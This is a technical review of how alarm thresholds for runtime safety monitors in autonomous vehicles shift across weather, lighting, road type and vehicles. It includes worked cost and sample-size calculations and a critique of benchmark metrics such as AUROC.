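An object detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and the system ignores objects that score below a threshold. Bad conditions often lower these scores. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set the threshold so that a standard camera detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average. On real traffic photographs, with a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a threshold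 calibrated on clear days, it missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night.

### A threshold that is right only on average

Collecting calibration data from every kind of road may not solve the problem of shifting scores. As with the motorway and tunnels, a threshold computed from pooled data can produce nearly all its false alarms in one context and miss most of the hazards in another.

A hypothetical car spends half its time on dry roads by day and half on wet roads at night. Normal scores average 0.030 by day and 0.045 at night, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in both cases. A hazard adds 0.015 to the score in either setting. An engineer pools all the normal scores and finds that a threshold of 0.051 gives a 5% false alarm rate.

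| | Dry day | Wet night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, pooled threshold (0.051) | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Recall, pooled threshold | 10% | 96% | 53% |
| False alarms, separate thresholds (0.038 and 0.053) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Recall, separate thresholds | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The pooled threshold misses nine out of ten daytime hazards, because a hazard by day produces the same scores as an uneventful wet night. With separate thresholds and the same average false alarm rate, recall would be 91% in both settings. The 5% average also depends on the mix of driving. If winter raises the share of wet nights to 80%, the overall false alarm rate rises to 8%, although the scores within each setting haven't changed.

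In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pooling using a simulated research car whose four wheels steer and drive independently. They took the road geometry from measurements of the inner-city ring road in Braunschweig, Germany, and simulated 33,300 manoeuvres, most with weakened or failed steering or drive. A neural network predicted a range for how far the car would stray from its planned path. They then used 4,000 calibration runs to adjust the range so that it would contain the true deviation 90% of the time.

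On 4,000 test runs, the range contained the true deviation in 90.8% of cases. It did so in 94.3% of cases on straight roads and gentle curves, but in 84.8% on road segments with bends of less than about 330 metres in radius. The range missed the true deviation almost three times as often on the tighter bends (15.2% against 5.7%), but anyone who checked only the overall figure would have concluded that the calibration had worked.

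The gap can be much wider for groups that make up a small part of the data. *CHOIR* (2026) describes a model that predicts injury severity from crash records, giving a set of likely categories for each person. With a pooled threshold, the set contained the recorded category for 94.7% of baseline drivers. For higher-risk groups, the figure was between 37.4% and 62.4%, and it was lowest for people who weren't wearing an available seat belt. The model works on crash records after the event and doesn't monitor a car, but a pooled threshold in a monitor has the same problem, because the majority determines the threshold and the people most at risk are usually in the minority.

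Drivers also differ, which matters if a person has to take over when the alarm sounds. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (2014) models a warning whose timing depends on how quickly people brake. A warning early enough for slow drivers is unnecessary for fast ones, who would have braked in time without it, so a population-wide threshold gives some drivers far more false alarms than others. Using the individual driver's reaction times reduced the false alarm rate in the paper's example to 29.5%. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still high because one person's reactions also vary from moment to moment.

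Even vehicles of the same model may need different treatment. For *EngineAD*, Hojjati, Roth and colleagues (2026) recorded engine sensor data from 25 trucks of one make and model for six months, and technicians labeled the periods that pointed to developing faults. For each truck, the team trained nine kinds of detector on normal data. Where a detector needed a threshold, they set it at the 95th percentile of that truck's training scores. The F1 score of the simplest detector, which measures the distance from an average normal segment, ranged from 0.21 on one truck to 0.93 on another. Averaged over the fleet, all nine detectors scored 0.64 or 0.65, so performance depended far more on the truck than on the algorithm.

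This experiment is only indirect evidence about threshold transfer. Each truck had its own threshold, so the spread shows that one rule for setting thresholds gives very different results across a fleet. The team didn't test a single threshold value on all 25 trucks. F1 also depends on how common faults are in the test data. A detector that flagged every segment would have an F1 of 0.95 on a truck with 90% faulty segments and 0.18 on one with 10%, so part of the spread may come from differences in the share of faulty segments. Engine faults are also not driving hazards. Still, the result is a reason not to calibrate on one or two test vehicles and assume that the rest of the fleet will behave the same way.

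### The same score, a different danger

The examples so far assume that the monitor should keep the same false alarm rate everywhere. But a score is useful only because it indicates danger, and the relationship between scores and danger can change even when the distribution of scores stays the same.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The researchers trained a small neural network as the controller, then changed the gravity, the pole's length or its mass. For each setting, they ran 100 simulations of up to 20 time steps and measured how likely the resulting motion was under the training data and how far the system stayed from its safety limits (a tilt of 12 degrees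 and a displacement of 2.4 units).

For many settings, the likelihood dropped sharply while the safety margin stayed large. The network performed well on average when the pole's mass changed, but did worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths. A monitor that raised an alarm at a fixed level of unfamiliarity could therefore give a useful warning about gravity and a false alarm about mass. Lin and colleagues concluded that a monitor should predict safety violations directly, and then built one. The cart-pole is a toy problem with a four-number state and no camera. The experiment shows that unfamiliar states can be safe, but not how often they are safe on a road.

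Scores with a physical unit have the same problem. Chahine and colleagues staged six pairs of cut-ins with their simulated small-scale car. In each pair, the other vehicle followed the same path relative to the car, but the neighbouring lane was open in one version and blocked in the other. No threshold on the distance to the other vehicle could separate the two versions, because that distance was the same in both, although the car had an escape route only when the lane was open. The team's own score, which measures how much effort the motion planner needs to keep the car clear of obstacles, was 0 with the lane open and about 14 with it blocked.

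Their tests are also a partial counterexample to the claim that thresholds don't transfer. The team kept all thresholds fixed and reran the 2,000 test scenarios under eleven changed conditions, including less tyre grip, a heavier car, weaker brakes and delayed sensors. For 27.5% of the collisions that braking could still have prevented in the original conditions, the new score raised a timely alarm and none of the fifteen geometric monitors did. Across all the changes to the car and its tyres, this share stayed between 23.4% and 27.5%. It fell to 19.8% with a sensor delay of 100 milliseconds, and to 17.0% when noise and lost measurements were added to the delay. A score based on the difficulty of escaping may therefore transfer better than one based on appearance. But these figures don't include the false alarm rate under each change, which also determines whether a threshold transfers.

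*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a study by two NVIDIA researchers, suggests that the tolerable level of a disturbance also depends on the manoeuvre. The researchers tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path and writes a short explanation for it, on 1,996 clips of real driving. They added random noise to the camera images at four strengths, σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70. They defined the tolerated noise as the highest strength at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. For all clips together, this limit was σ = 50.

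| Manoeuvre | Clips | Tolerated noise (σ) | 95% interval | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stopping at a signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |

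Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute the differences to the precision each manoeuvre requires. A traffic light is still recognisable in a noisy image, while nudging past a parked car requires knowing the position of the lane boundary to within centimetres. If they are right, a single limit of 50 is too strict at intersections and too loose for nudging.

The explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. All seven intervals include both 50 and 70, so the data are compatible with a single limit for every manoeuvre. The figure for nudging comes from seven clips. The researchers tested no strength above 70, so four of the limits could be higher. For the clips with a classified manoeuvre, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres against an allowed 2.209, so a difference of half a centimetre determined whether the aggregate limit was 50 or 70.

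The last column of the table is better supported. It covers the cases in which noise changed the model's written explanation, and gives the share in which the planned path also moved by an especially large distance. For stopping at a signal this was about 71 of 602 cases, against 13 of 450 for lane keeping. The model tolerated more noise at signals, but its failures there were more often large ones. (The study did not simulate collisions, so a large deviation is only a stand-in for real harm.)

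The study measured how much noise a planner tolerates, not an anomaly score, and it involved no monitor, so it applies to thresholds only by analogy. A monitor that raised an alarm at a fixed level of image noise might need a different level for a junction than for a parked car.

*Lost in Fog* (2026), an earlier study by the same two researchers, did include an alarm, using the same model and clips. The alarm went off whenever noise changed the written explanation, and a case counted as unsafe if the path deviated by more than 5 metres. With weak noise (σ = 10), the alarm caught 78.7% of unsafe cases and had a false alarm rate of 4.1%. With strong noise (σ = 70), it caught 63.3% and had a false alarm rate of 27.1%. Both rates got worse because the explanations and the planned paths no longer changed together. If the scores had only shifted upwards, the alarm would have caught more unsafe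 cases as well as raising more false alarms. The rule needs a clean copy of every image for comparison, so it can't run in a car as it stands.

### Different hazards and different costs

The best threshold can change even if a score has the same distribution and meaning everywhere, because it depends on how common hazards are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

The rule follows from comparing the expected cost of raising an alarm with that of staying silent. Let *p* be the share of windows that are hazardous, *C*_F the cost of a false alarm and *C*_M the cost of a miss. Let *f*₁(*s*) and *f*₀(*s*) describe how often a score *s* occurs in hazardous and in safe windows. We assume a correct alarm costs nothing.

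1. Given a score *s*, the probability of a hazard is *q* = *p f*₁(*s*) / [*p f*₁(*s*) + (1 − *p*) *f*₀(*s*)].
2. An alarm costs (1 − *q*) *C*_F on average, since it is false with probability 1 − *q*. Silence costs *q C*_M.
3. An alarm is therefore the cheaper choice if *q C*_M > (1 − *q*) *C*_F.
4. Substituting *q* and rearranging gives *f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*) > (*C*_F/*C*_M) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common the score is in hazardous windows than in safe ones. The right side contains only costs and the frequency of hazards. Step 3 is equivalent to a threshold on the probability itself, *q* > *C*_F/(*C*_F + *C*_M). *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) uses the same two costs and gives an example in which an unnoticed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, an alarm is worthwhile once the probability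 of a collision exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

The right side can differ greatly between a car park and a motorway. The figures below are invented, with the cost of a brief stop in a car park set to 1. In both places, scores average 0 for safe windows and 2 for hazardous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, so that only the right side differs.

| | Car park | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazardous windows | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
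| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of a miss | 100 | 20,000 |
| Likelihood ratio needed for an alarm | 2 | 10 |
| Threshold on the score | 1.34 | 2.15 |
| False alarm rate | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Recall | 74% | 44% |

The motorway needs a higher threshold than the car park, even though a missed hazard there causes 200 times as much loss. Hazards are much rarer on the motorway and sudden braking in fast traffic is much more harmful, so frequent alarms do more harm than good. On the motorway, the average loss from mistakes is 1.43 per window with the right threshold and 2.30 with the car park's threshold. Switching the monitor off would reduce the latter to 2.00.

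Bad weather changes both the frequency of hazards and the scores. Suppose fog on the motorway makes hazards ten times as common and raises every score by 1. The best threshold would be 3.15 if only the scores rose and 1.0 if only the hazards became more common. With both changes it is 2.0, close to the original 2.15. The false alarm rate at that threshold is 16%, ten times the old rate, and recall is 84%. An engineer who raised the threshold to 3.15 to restore the old false alarm rate would also bring recall back down to 44%, and the weighted total of misses and false alarms would be about 80% higher than at 2.0.

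Stocco and Calzana had trained the steering networks until they could complete sunny laps without a crash. In the new conditions, 526 of 16,768 labeled windows (3.1%) came shortly before a crash, so some increase in SelfOracle's alarms was appropriate. Whether the actual increase was too large depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed warning, which the experiment didn't specify.

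Because costs are hard to agree on, many designers set a false alarm budget instead, as *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does for an acoustic monitor that warns of hidden hazards. Such a budget doesn't depend on *p*, so the threshold stays the same if hazards become more common.

Results from Taylor and colleagues' object detector show that keeping error rates constant and minimizing total weighted error can require different thresholds. Holding missed objects at 20% on night images required a confidence threshold so low that each image contained between 43 and 117 false detections. The team then dropped the 20% limit and minimized a weighted total, counting each missed object as a fixed number of false detections. Separate thresholds for each weather condition now brought no benefit, with totals between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of a single threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore have very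 different error rates from one road to the next and still be close to the best choice by this weighted measure.

That result holds only if a given confidence corresponds to the same probability of a real object in every condition. Taylor and colleagues also built a version that estimates this probability for each detection and keeps those above a cut-off. If a miss counts as much as ten false detections, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1%. In real fog, 17% of the detections with estimates near that cut-off were real objects, so the rule discarded detections that it should have kept.

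## The work of tuning for each dataset, and what benchmark scores leave out

If normal scores, hazards and the consequences of errors all change with the road, engineers can tune a separate threshold for each context. Calculating the thresholds is simple. Most of the work is recording and labelling the data, and engineers have to repeat much of it whenever the car changes.

### Six steps

1. Record normal driving in every context that will have its own threshold. *Know Unreported Roadway Incidents in Real-time* (2024) describes a traffic incident detector whose outputs vary between road segments, and sets aside a separate dataset just for tuning the threshold.
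2. Collect failures and label them. Stocco and Calzana published a set of 765 simulated crashes and departures from the road. They also had to decide how many frames to ignore after each crash while the car recovers (they chose 60, more than five seconds).
3. Choose a measure to optimize, such as F1 or the geometric mean of recall and specificity.
4. Search for the best threshold. This is fast for a single score, but most monitors have other settings too. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) combines scores with a weight of 0.7 on three datasets and 0.9 on a fourth.
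5. Check the threshold on data that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Start again when the software or a sensor changes.

Small decisions in step 2 can change the results. Grewal and colleagues used recordings made on different computers at different frame rates, so a window of 15 frames didn't always cover the same length of time. When they adjusted the windows to the actual frame rate, the scores of the two older monitors in their comparison changed.

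Step 5 matters even when the road stays the same. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a system that recognises coughs in sound recordings and rejects any sound too far from a typical cough. A distance threshold of 39.5 gave an F1 of 82.0% on the validation data but only 34.3% on test data from the same dataset. The system's definition of a typical cough came from those same validation coughs, so their distances were too small. True coughs in the test data averaged 44.7, so the system rejected many of them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) suggests keeping calibration runs strictly separate from training runs to avoid threshold problems in robots.

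The amount of work in step 6 depends on what has changed. After an update to the monitor, engineers can recompute the scores from stored images. A new camera produces different images, so they have to drive the routes again. A new driving network fails in different places, which makes the old failure labels unreliable. In SelfOracle's tests, the same tracks and weather produced 196 hazardous windows with one steering network, 209 with another and 121 with a third.

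### How much driving a strict limit requires

Suppose engineers want evidence that the false alarm rate in one context is below 1 in 10,000 windows. With three-second windows, that is about one false alarm every eight hours. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of recording *n* independent safe windows without an alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

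*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For *p* = 1/10,000, this gives about 30,000 alarm-free windows, or 25 hours of driving. An ODD with four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five road types has 60 contexts, and testing them all takes 1.8 million windows, or 1,500 hours. To be 95% confident that the limit holds in all 60 contexts, a tester needs about 71,000 windows per context, or 4.3 million in total.

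These figures are optimistic because neighbouring windows are not independent. If only one window per minute provides new information, the 1,500 hours become 30,000 hours. The test also allows no false alarms. A monitor with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 windows without one. To give this monitor an 80% chance of passing, engineers would need about 195,000 windows per context and would have to allow up to 12 alarms.

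Recall has to be tested separately. To show with 95% confidence that its recall exceeds 95%, a monitor must detect 59 independent failures without a miss. Repeating this test in each of 60 contexts would take 3,540 failures, more than four times as many as Stocco and Calzana collected in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

A looser limit takes much less data to test. If windows are independent, 59 of them without an alarm, or three minutes of driving, are enough to show that the false alarm rate is below 5%. But a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 60 false alarms an hour.

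### Tuning for an unknown threat

Even extensive tuning covers only the conditions that engineers thought of. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied monitors that encounter a threat missing from their tuning data, using image classification rather than driving. They tested 24 monitors, one for each combination of three datasets of small images (two of everyday objects and animals, one of house numbers), two networks and four scoring methods. Each monitor had to reject images that the network had misclassified and accept the rest.

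The researchers tested the monitors against nine threats, one at a time. Three were sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three were changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three were adversarial attacks, meaning small alterations calculated to fool the network. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images.

| Tuning set | What the engineer knows in advance |
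|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | Nothing about any threat |
| Ordinary images and the actual threat | Exactly which threat will come |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | Various threats, but not the one that will come |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | The actual threat among many others |

They then tested every threshold on a separate half of the ordinary images and a separate half of the images with the actual threat. That made 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 runs.

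The researchers first tuned for F1. In 116 of the 864 runs (13%), the resulting threshold rejected every test image because of the mix of correctly classified and misclassified images in the tuning set. A monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *p* of misclassified images, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). If 80% of the tuning images are misclassified, its F1 is 0.89, which a more selective threshold may not beat. Its geometric mean of recall and specificity is 0 because it accepts no correct predictions. The researchers therefore continued with the geometric mean and with F1 after oversampling the rarer class to balance the data.

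By both measures, tuning on ordinary images and the actual threat worked best. Adding the eight other threats made results worse. Once those eight were in the tuning set, including the actual threat made no statistically significant difference, because its images were only a small part of the data.

The other threats were also a poor substitute when the actual threat was missing. Tuning with them worked better than tuning with ordinary images alone when Dang and colleagues tuned for balanced F1, but worse when they tuned for the geometric mean. They then compared the better version of each approach. Tuning with ordinary images alone for the geometric mean gave better geometric means on the test images, with no significant difference in F1. They recommend this option when nothing is known about future threats.

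One example suggests why a broad collection of threats can lead to a poorly set threshold. The collection contains strange-looking images that the network still classifies correctly and barely altered ones that it gets wrong. The scores of correct and incorrect predictions therefore both spread out, and the threshold ends up too low with one measure and too high with the other.

The study also tested the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. This rule gave lower recall, F1 and geometric mean than tuning for the geometric mean, but higher precision and specificity.

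Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to cars. The researchers compared the tuning sets by average rank, which shows how consistently one beats another but not by how much. When a tuning set included the actual threat, the threat had the same strength as in the test. An engineer who prepares for fog doesn't know how dense it will be, so the benefit of knowing the threat would probably be smaller on the road. Even the tuning set with only ordinary images had labels marking the network's mistakes, which occurred on 7% to 27% of those images. A recording of failure-free driving has no such mistakes to use for tuning.

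Dang and colleagues left object detection for later work. Two years later, Dario and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, tested monitors on a runway detector for landing aircraft. They did not repeat the comparison of tuning sets, and nobody seems to have repeated it directly on driving data. Their monitor for brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, with cut-offs set from training images, flagged 19% of 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. The cut-offs excluded 1% of training images at each extreme of each property, so the monitor could have flagged at most 8% of those images. It caught 20% of the images on which the detector made a mistake but also rejected 19% of those the detector handled correctly, so it was barely better than rejecting images at random. The monitor is meant to find unusual images, and many of the detector's mistakes occurred in ordinary ones.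 Together with two other monitors, it caught about half of the mistakes and rejected 39% of the correctly handled images.

### Similar rankings, different alarms

Many benchmarks avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder and its LSTM, a recurrent network, had almost the same AUROC, but at the 5% setting the autoencoder's recall was 77.0% and the LSTM's was 9.8%. The LSTM scored slightly higher on the area under the precision-recall curve, which also needs no threshold, with 0.329 against 0.320.

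AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged but can push every safe window above a fixed threshold. The LSTM had the opposite problem. Its threshold was too high for its scores, and its false alarm rate in the new weather was only 0.7%. The deep autoencoder, at its stricter setting, had a recall of 11.0% and a false alarm rate of 1.2%. The LSTM's score was therefore probably about as good as the deep autoencoder's at such low false alarm rates, and a lower threshold would have caught more failures. Stocco and Calzana didn't publish the LSTM's recall at a lower threshold.

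AUROC can also hide differences between contexts. In the earlier example of dry days and wet nights, a hazard adds three standard deviations to the score in both settings, so the AUROC is 0.98 in each. A benchmark that averages the two would report 0.98, even though using one threshold for both gives a recall of 10% by day and 96% at night. The AUROC on the pooled windows is 0.87, which suggests a problem but doesn't show which context causes it.

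The false alarm rate at 95% recall does use a threshold, but evaluators choose it using the test labels. The rate can still reveal problems that don't show up in other measures. In *AnomalyClaw* (2026), a detector tested on road images had an AUROC of 0.969 but a false alarm rate of 16.7% at 95% recall.

Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compiled results for methods that look for unfamiliar obstacles in street photographs. On one benchmark, the method LR had the second-best area under the precision-recall curve of 16 methods, but its false alarm rate at 95% recall was 100%. Presumably it gave some obstacle pixels the lowest possible score, so finding 95% of them meant flagging the whole road. On the other benchmark, its false alarm rate was 0.2%. Another method, RbA, had a rate of 0.08% on one benchmark and 22.57% on the other,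 even with the best threshold for each. Using one threshold for both could not have lowered either rate without reducing recall below 95%.

These benchmarks also count only pixels on the road and pavement. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that a monitor in a car processes the whole image, including sky, buildings and vegetation, where false alarms don't affect the standard scores. It therefore adds a test on full frames.

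Benchmark scores also leave out how quickly a detector responds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes detectors that separate normal from abnormal well but whose scores are slow to cross the calibrated threshold. It recommends that designers decide whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most before they choose a detector.

### Choosing a threshold with the answers in view

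Researchers who report results at a threshold often pick it after seeing the failures. Grewal and colleagues tried five accepted false alarm rates and reported each monitor's results at the rate that worked best on the recorded failures. The table lists each rate as a confidence level, which is one minus the rate.

| Monitor | Best level | Recall | Precision | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.999 | 94% | 96% | 94% |
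| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.999 | 94% | 78% | 90% |
| Dropout, 32 samples | 0.99 | 92% | 37% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 0.99 | 79% | 60% | 75% |
| Attention maps | 0.95 | 88% | 24% | 66% |

(The dropout monitor uses one network, randomly switches off some of its neurons and measures how much the steering angle varies over repeated runs.)

The team also used the evaluation results to select the best of 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles. The experiment involved 232 models, 15.7 million uncertainty scores and 11.5 days of computing. Selecting winners on the test data tends to make them look better than they would on new data. The ensembles did well at all five confidence levels, however, while the dropout monitors got worse at the three strictest. A designer without recorded failures can therefore choose the wrong level for an ensemble and still have a useful monitor.

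The 78% precision in the table for the ensemble of five is the plain average of 42% in severe weather, 91% in milder weather and 100% with deliberately faulty steering networks. Precision also depends on how many failures a test contains. If the severe-weather test had contained a tenth as many, with the same recall and the same number of false alarms, the 42% would have dropped to about 7%. The paper is also unclear about where the false alarms come from. Its description of the method refers to normal drives, but its results section says that precision was measured in anomalous conditions.

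SelfOracle's results show how misleading precision can be when failure rates differ. The table compares the variational autoencoder's performance when paired with each of two steering networks, at the 5% setting and in new weather.

| Steering network | Hazardous windows | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 76.0% | 13.4% | 32.9% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 81.0% | 9.6% | 20.0% |

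With Chauffeur, the monitor caught a larger share of failures and raised false alarms in a smaller share of safe windows, yet its precision was much lower because Chauffeur crashed less often, which left fewer failures among more safe windows.

Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds from one normal simulation for each of three test sets. If a simulation lasts eight minutes and each window lasts one second, it contains 480 windows. At a confidence level of 0.999, only about half a window should exceed the threshold on average, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the fitted curve. Even if none of the 480 windows raises an alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be 0.6%, or 22 an hour.

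A 2026 experiment with a small-scale car shows the risk of choosing a threshold by looking at both classes. In the experiment, reported in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, a laser blinded the car's depth camera and a classifier was trained to recognise the attack. A threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, picked from the plot described earlier, gave 3.98% false alarms and no missed attacks.

The same chapter reports a five-fold cross-validation, which tests the classifier on each fifth of the data in turn after training it on the rest. In this test, the same type of classifier had a recall of 89.4%, so it missed about one attack sample in ten. Its published precision and the class sizes imply a false alarm rate of about 22%. The favourable result may reflect an unusual part of the data, because the plotted fifth of the dataset has only 22% normal samples, against 51% in the whole dataset.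 The cross-validation probably used the usual default cut-off of 0.5, so a different threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two results.

### A fair test of threshold transfer

Researchers in other fields already use parts of a better procedure. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) selects one threshold per detector on validation data and keeps it for every later test, because labels from the new domain would not be available in practice. *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) treats each known attack in turn as unknown, finds the best threshold for it and averages the results. A driving monitor can combine the two ideas.

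1. Divide the recordings by context, and keep each drive or stretch of road on one side of the split. Dario and colleagues split their images by runway for this reason, since pictures of the same runway are too similar to count as new data.
2. Fix the threshold rule and the error target before looking at any test result.
3. Leave one context out and set the threshold using the others. To test the monitor in a completely new context, leave it out of the training data as well.
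4. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the missing context. Then repeat for every other context.
5. Report false alarms, recall and warning time for each context, and give the worst results as well as the average.
6. Find the best threshold for each context in hindsight, using its labels, and compare.

A hypothetical monitor illustrates this test. Its normal scores average 0.030 on dry days, 0.036 on wet days, 0.040 on dry nights and 0.045 on wet nights. The standard deviation is 0.005 in all four contexts, and a hazard adds 0.015 to the score. The target is a 5% false alarm rate, averaged over the three contexts used for tuning.

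| Context left out | Frozen threshold | False alarms | Recall | Best recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.051 | 0% | 13% | 91% |
| Wet day | 0.051 | 0.2% | 53% | 91% |
| Dry night | 0.050 | 2% | 83% | 91% |
| Wet night | 0.046 | 44% | 100% | 91% |
| Average | | 12% | 62% | 91% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row. The monitor detects almost nothing on dry days and raises an alarm in almost half of all safe windows on wet nights, but the average recall of 62% makes it look merely mediocre. The last column shows that the score works well in all four contexts and only the threshold fails to transfer. If the best recall in hindsight were also low, as with the street-photograph detector in smog, moving the threshold would not help and the monitor would need a better score.

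The worst result across contexts needs a confidence interval, because when there are many contexts, at least one is likely to look bad by chance. Suppose a monitor's true recall is 90% in all 60 contexts and each context has 20 independent failures. There is a 93% chance that at least one context will show a recall of 75% or lower.

The calibration sample can also change the result. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examines two detectors that take their threshold from a random sample of scores, so a new random seed changes the alarms even if the detector and the data stay the same. It recommends publishing the threshold rule, the calibration data and the final value, and reporting how much results vary between seeds if random sampling is unavoidable.

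Error rates don't measure how much safer the monitor makes the system. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for this: the safety gained by adding the monitor, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost. Calculating them for each left-out context would show whether a threshold that misses its false alarm target still prevents enough harm to justify the interruptions.

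## Thresholds that depend on the driving context

If normal scores differ between a dry street and a wet motorway, the alarm rule can differ too. Engineers can store a separate threshold for each context, rescale the score so that one threshold works in every context, or calculate the threshold from measurements such as speed. All three methods need information about the context that may be wrong or missing.

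### A table of thresholds

Engineers build a table by sorting the calibration recordings by context and setting a threshold for each group, for example at the 95% quantile of its normal scores. In the car, the monitor determines the current context from the map, the clock, the wipers or the camera, and looks up the matching threshold. In the earlier example of dry days and wet nights, a two-entry table raised average recall from 53% to 91% without adding false alarms.

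Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, report that studies of human drivers have used time-to-collision limits from about 1.5 to 4 seconds, and that the number of conflicts researchers find depends directly on the limit they choose. The gap drivers keep to the vehicle ahead changes with speed, visibility and road type. Harsh braking is more common in towns than on rural roads or motorways, and changing the cut-off for what counts as harsh also changes which drivers look riskiest.

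Kalantari and colleagues let the limits vary in data from 7,163 trips by 39 Belgian drivers. A measure that combined speed with the time gap to the vehicle ahead gave more stable and context-sensitive results than counting harsh manoeuvres. However, the team trained its models to predict "risky" and "normal" labels that came from these same varying limits. Good predictions therefore show that the labels are consistent, but they don't show that the moments labelled "risky" lead to crashes.

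A table of thresholds grows quickly, since four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five road types need 60 entries, each with its own data. The categories also have to reflect real differences. Two NVIDIA researchers measured noise limits for seven manoeuvres, but the results were so uncertain that a single limit could fit all seven. Rain also has no natural boundary between "light" and "heavy", so the threshold can jump when the weather has hardly changed.

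### One threshold on a normalised score

Engineers can store the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each context's normal scores instead of a threshold. The monitor then computes *z* = (*s* − *μ*)/*σ* for each score *s* and raises an alarm if *z* exceeds a value *k* that is the same for every context. This is equivalent to giving each context the threshold *μ* + *kσ*.

On the hypothetical motorway with tunnels, normal scores averaged 0.030 in the open and 0.060 in tunnels, with a standard deviation of 0.003 in both. For a 1% false alarm rate, *k* is 2.33, which gives thresholds of 0.037 in the open and 0.067 in tunnels. A score of 0.050 would now set off an alarm on the open road but not in a tunnel.

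Estimating a mean and a standard deviation takes less data than estimating a high quantile, but the method assumes that scores have distributions with the same shape in every context. If scores follow a normal distribution in one context and SelfOracle's Gamma distribution in another, *k* = 2.33 gives 1% false alarms in the first and 2% in the second.

Normalising also doesn't equalise recall. If a hazard adds the same amount to the score in every context, the monitor misses it more often where normal scores vary more. For example, when a hazard adds 0.015 and *k* allows 5% false alarms, recall is 91% where the standard deviation of normal scores is 0.005, but only 44% where it is 0.010.

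### Normalising by object class

An influential early version of context-dependent thresholds comes from road-anomaly segmentation, which detects unfamiliar objects in street photographs. For each pixel, a segmentation network computes a number called a logit for every class, such as road, car or train, and picks the class with the highest logit. A low maximum logit suggests that the pixel belongs to something unfamiliar.

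Typical maximum logits differ between classes. A dog that the network mistakes for road can have a higher maximum logit than a real train, so a single threshold may flag the train and miss the dog. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) normalised each pixel's maximum logit using the mean and standard deviation for its predicted class, computed on the training images. The context in this method is the predicted class rather than the weather or the road.

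They tested this on 100 photographs of real obstacles on roads. At 95% recall, the false alarm rate fell from 38.1% to 15.5%, and the AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.965. The AUROC can rise because normalising by class changes how pixels from different classes rank against each other. The network needed no retraining, and processing an image took 61.4 milliseconds instead of 60.5. Smoothing the scores over neighbouring pixels and class boundaries lowered the false alarm rate further, to 14.5%.

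Jung and colleagues also ran a small test of threshold transfer. They took the threshold that found 95% of obstacle pixels in those photographs and applied it to ordinary street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset recorded with the same camera setup. They marked every flagged pixel as unknown and measured how well the network still segmented the scenes. The standard accuracy measure, which compares predicted and true areas, fell from 80.3% to 26.2% with raw logits, but only to 68.7% with their full method. Normalising therefore made the threshold far more usable on a second dataset, although the two datasets are unusually alike.

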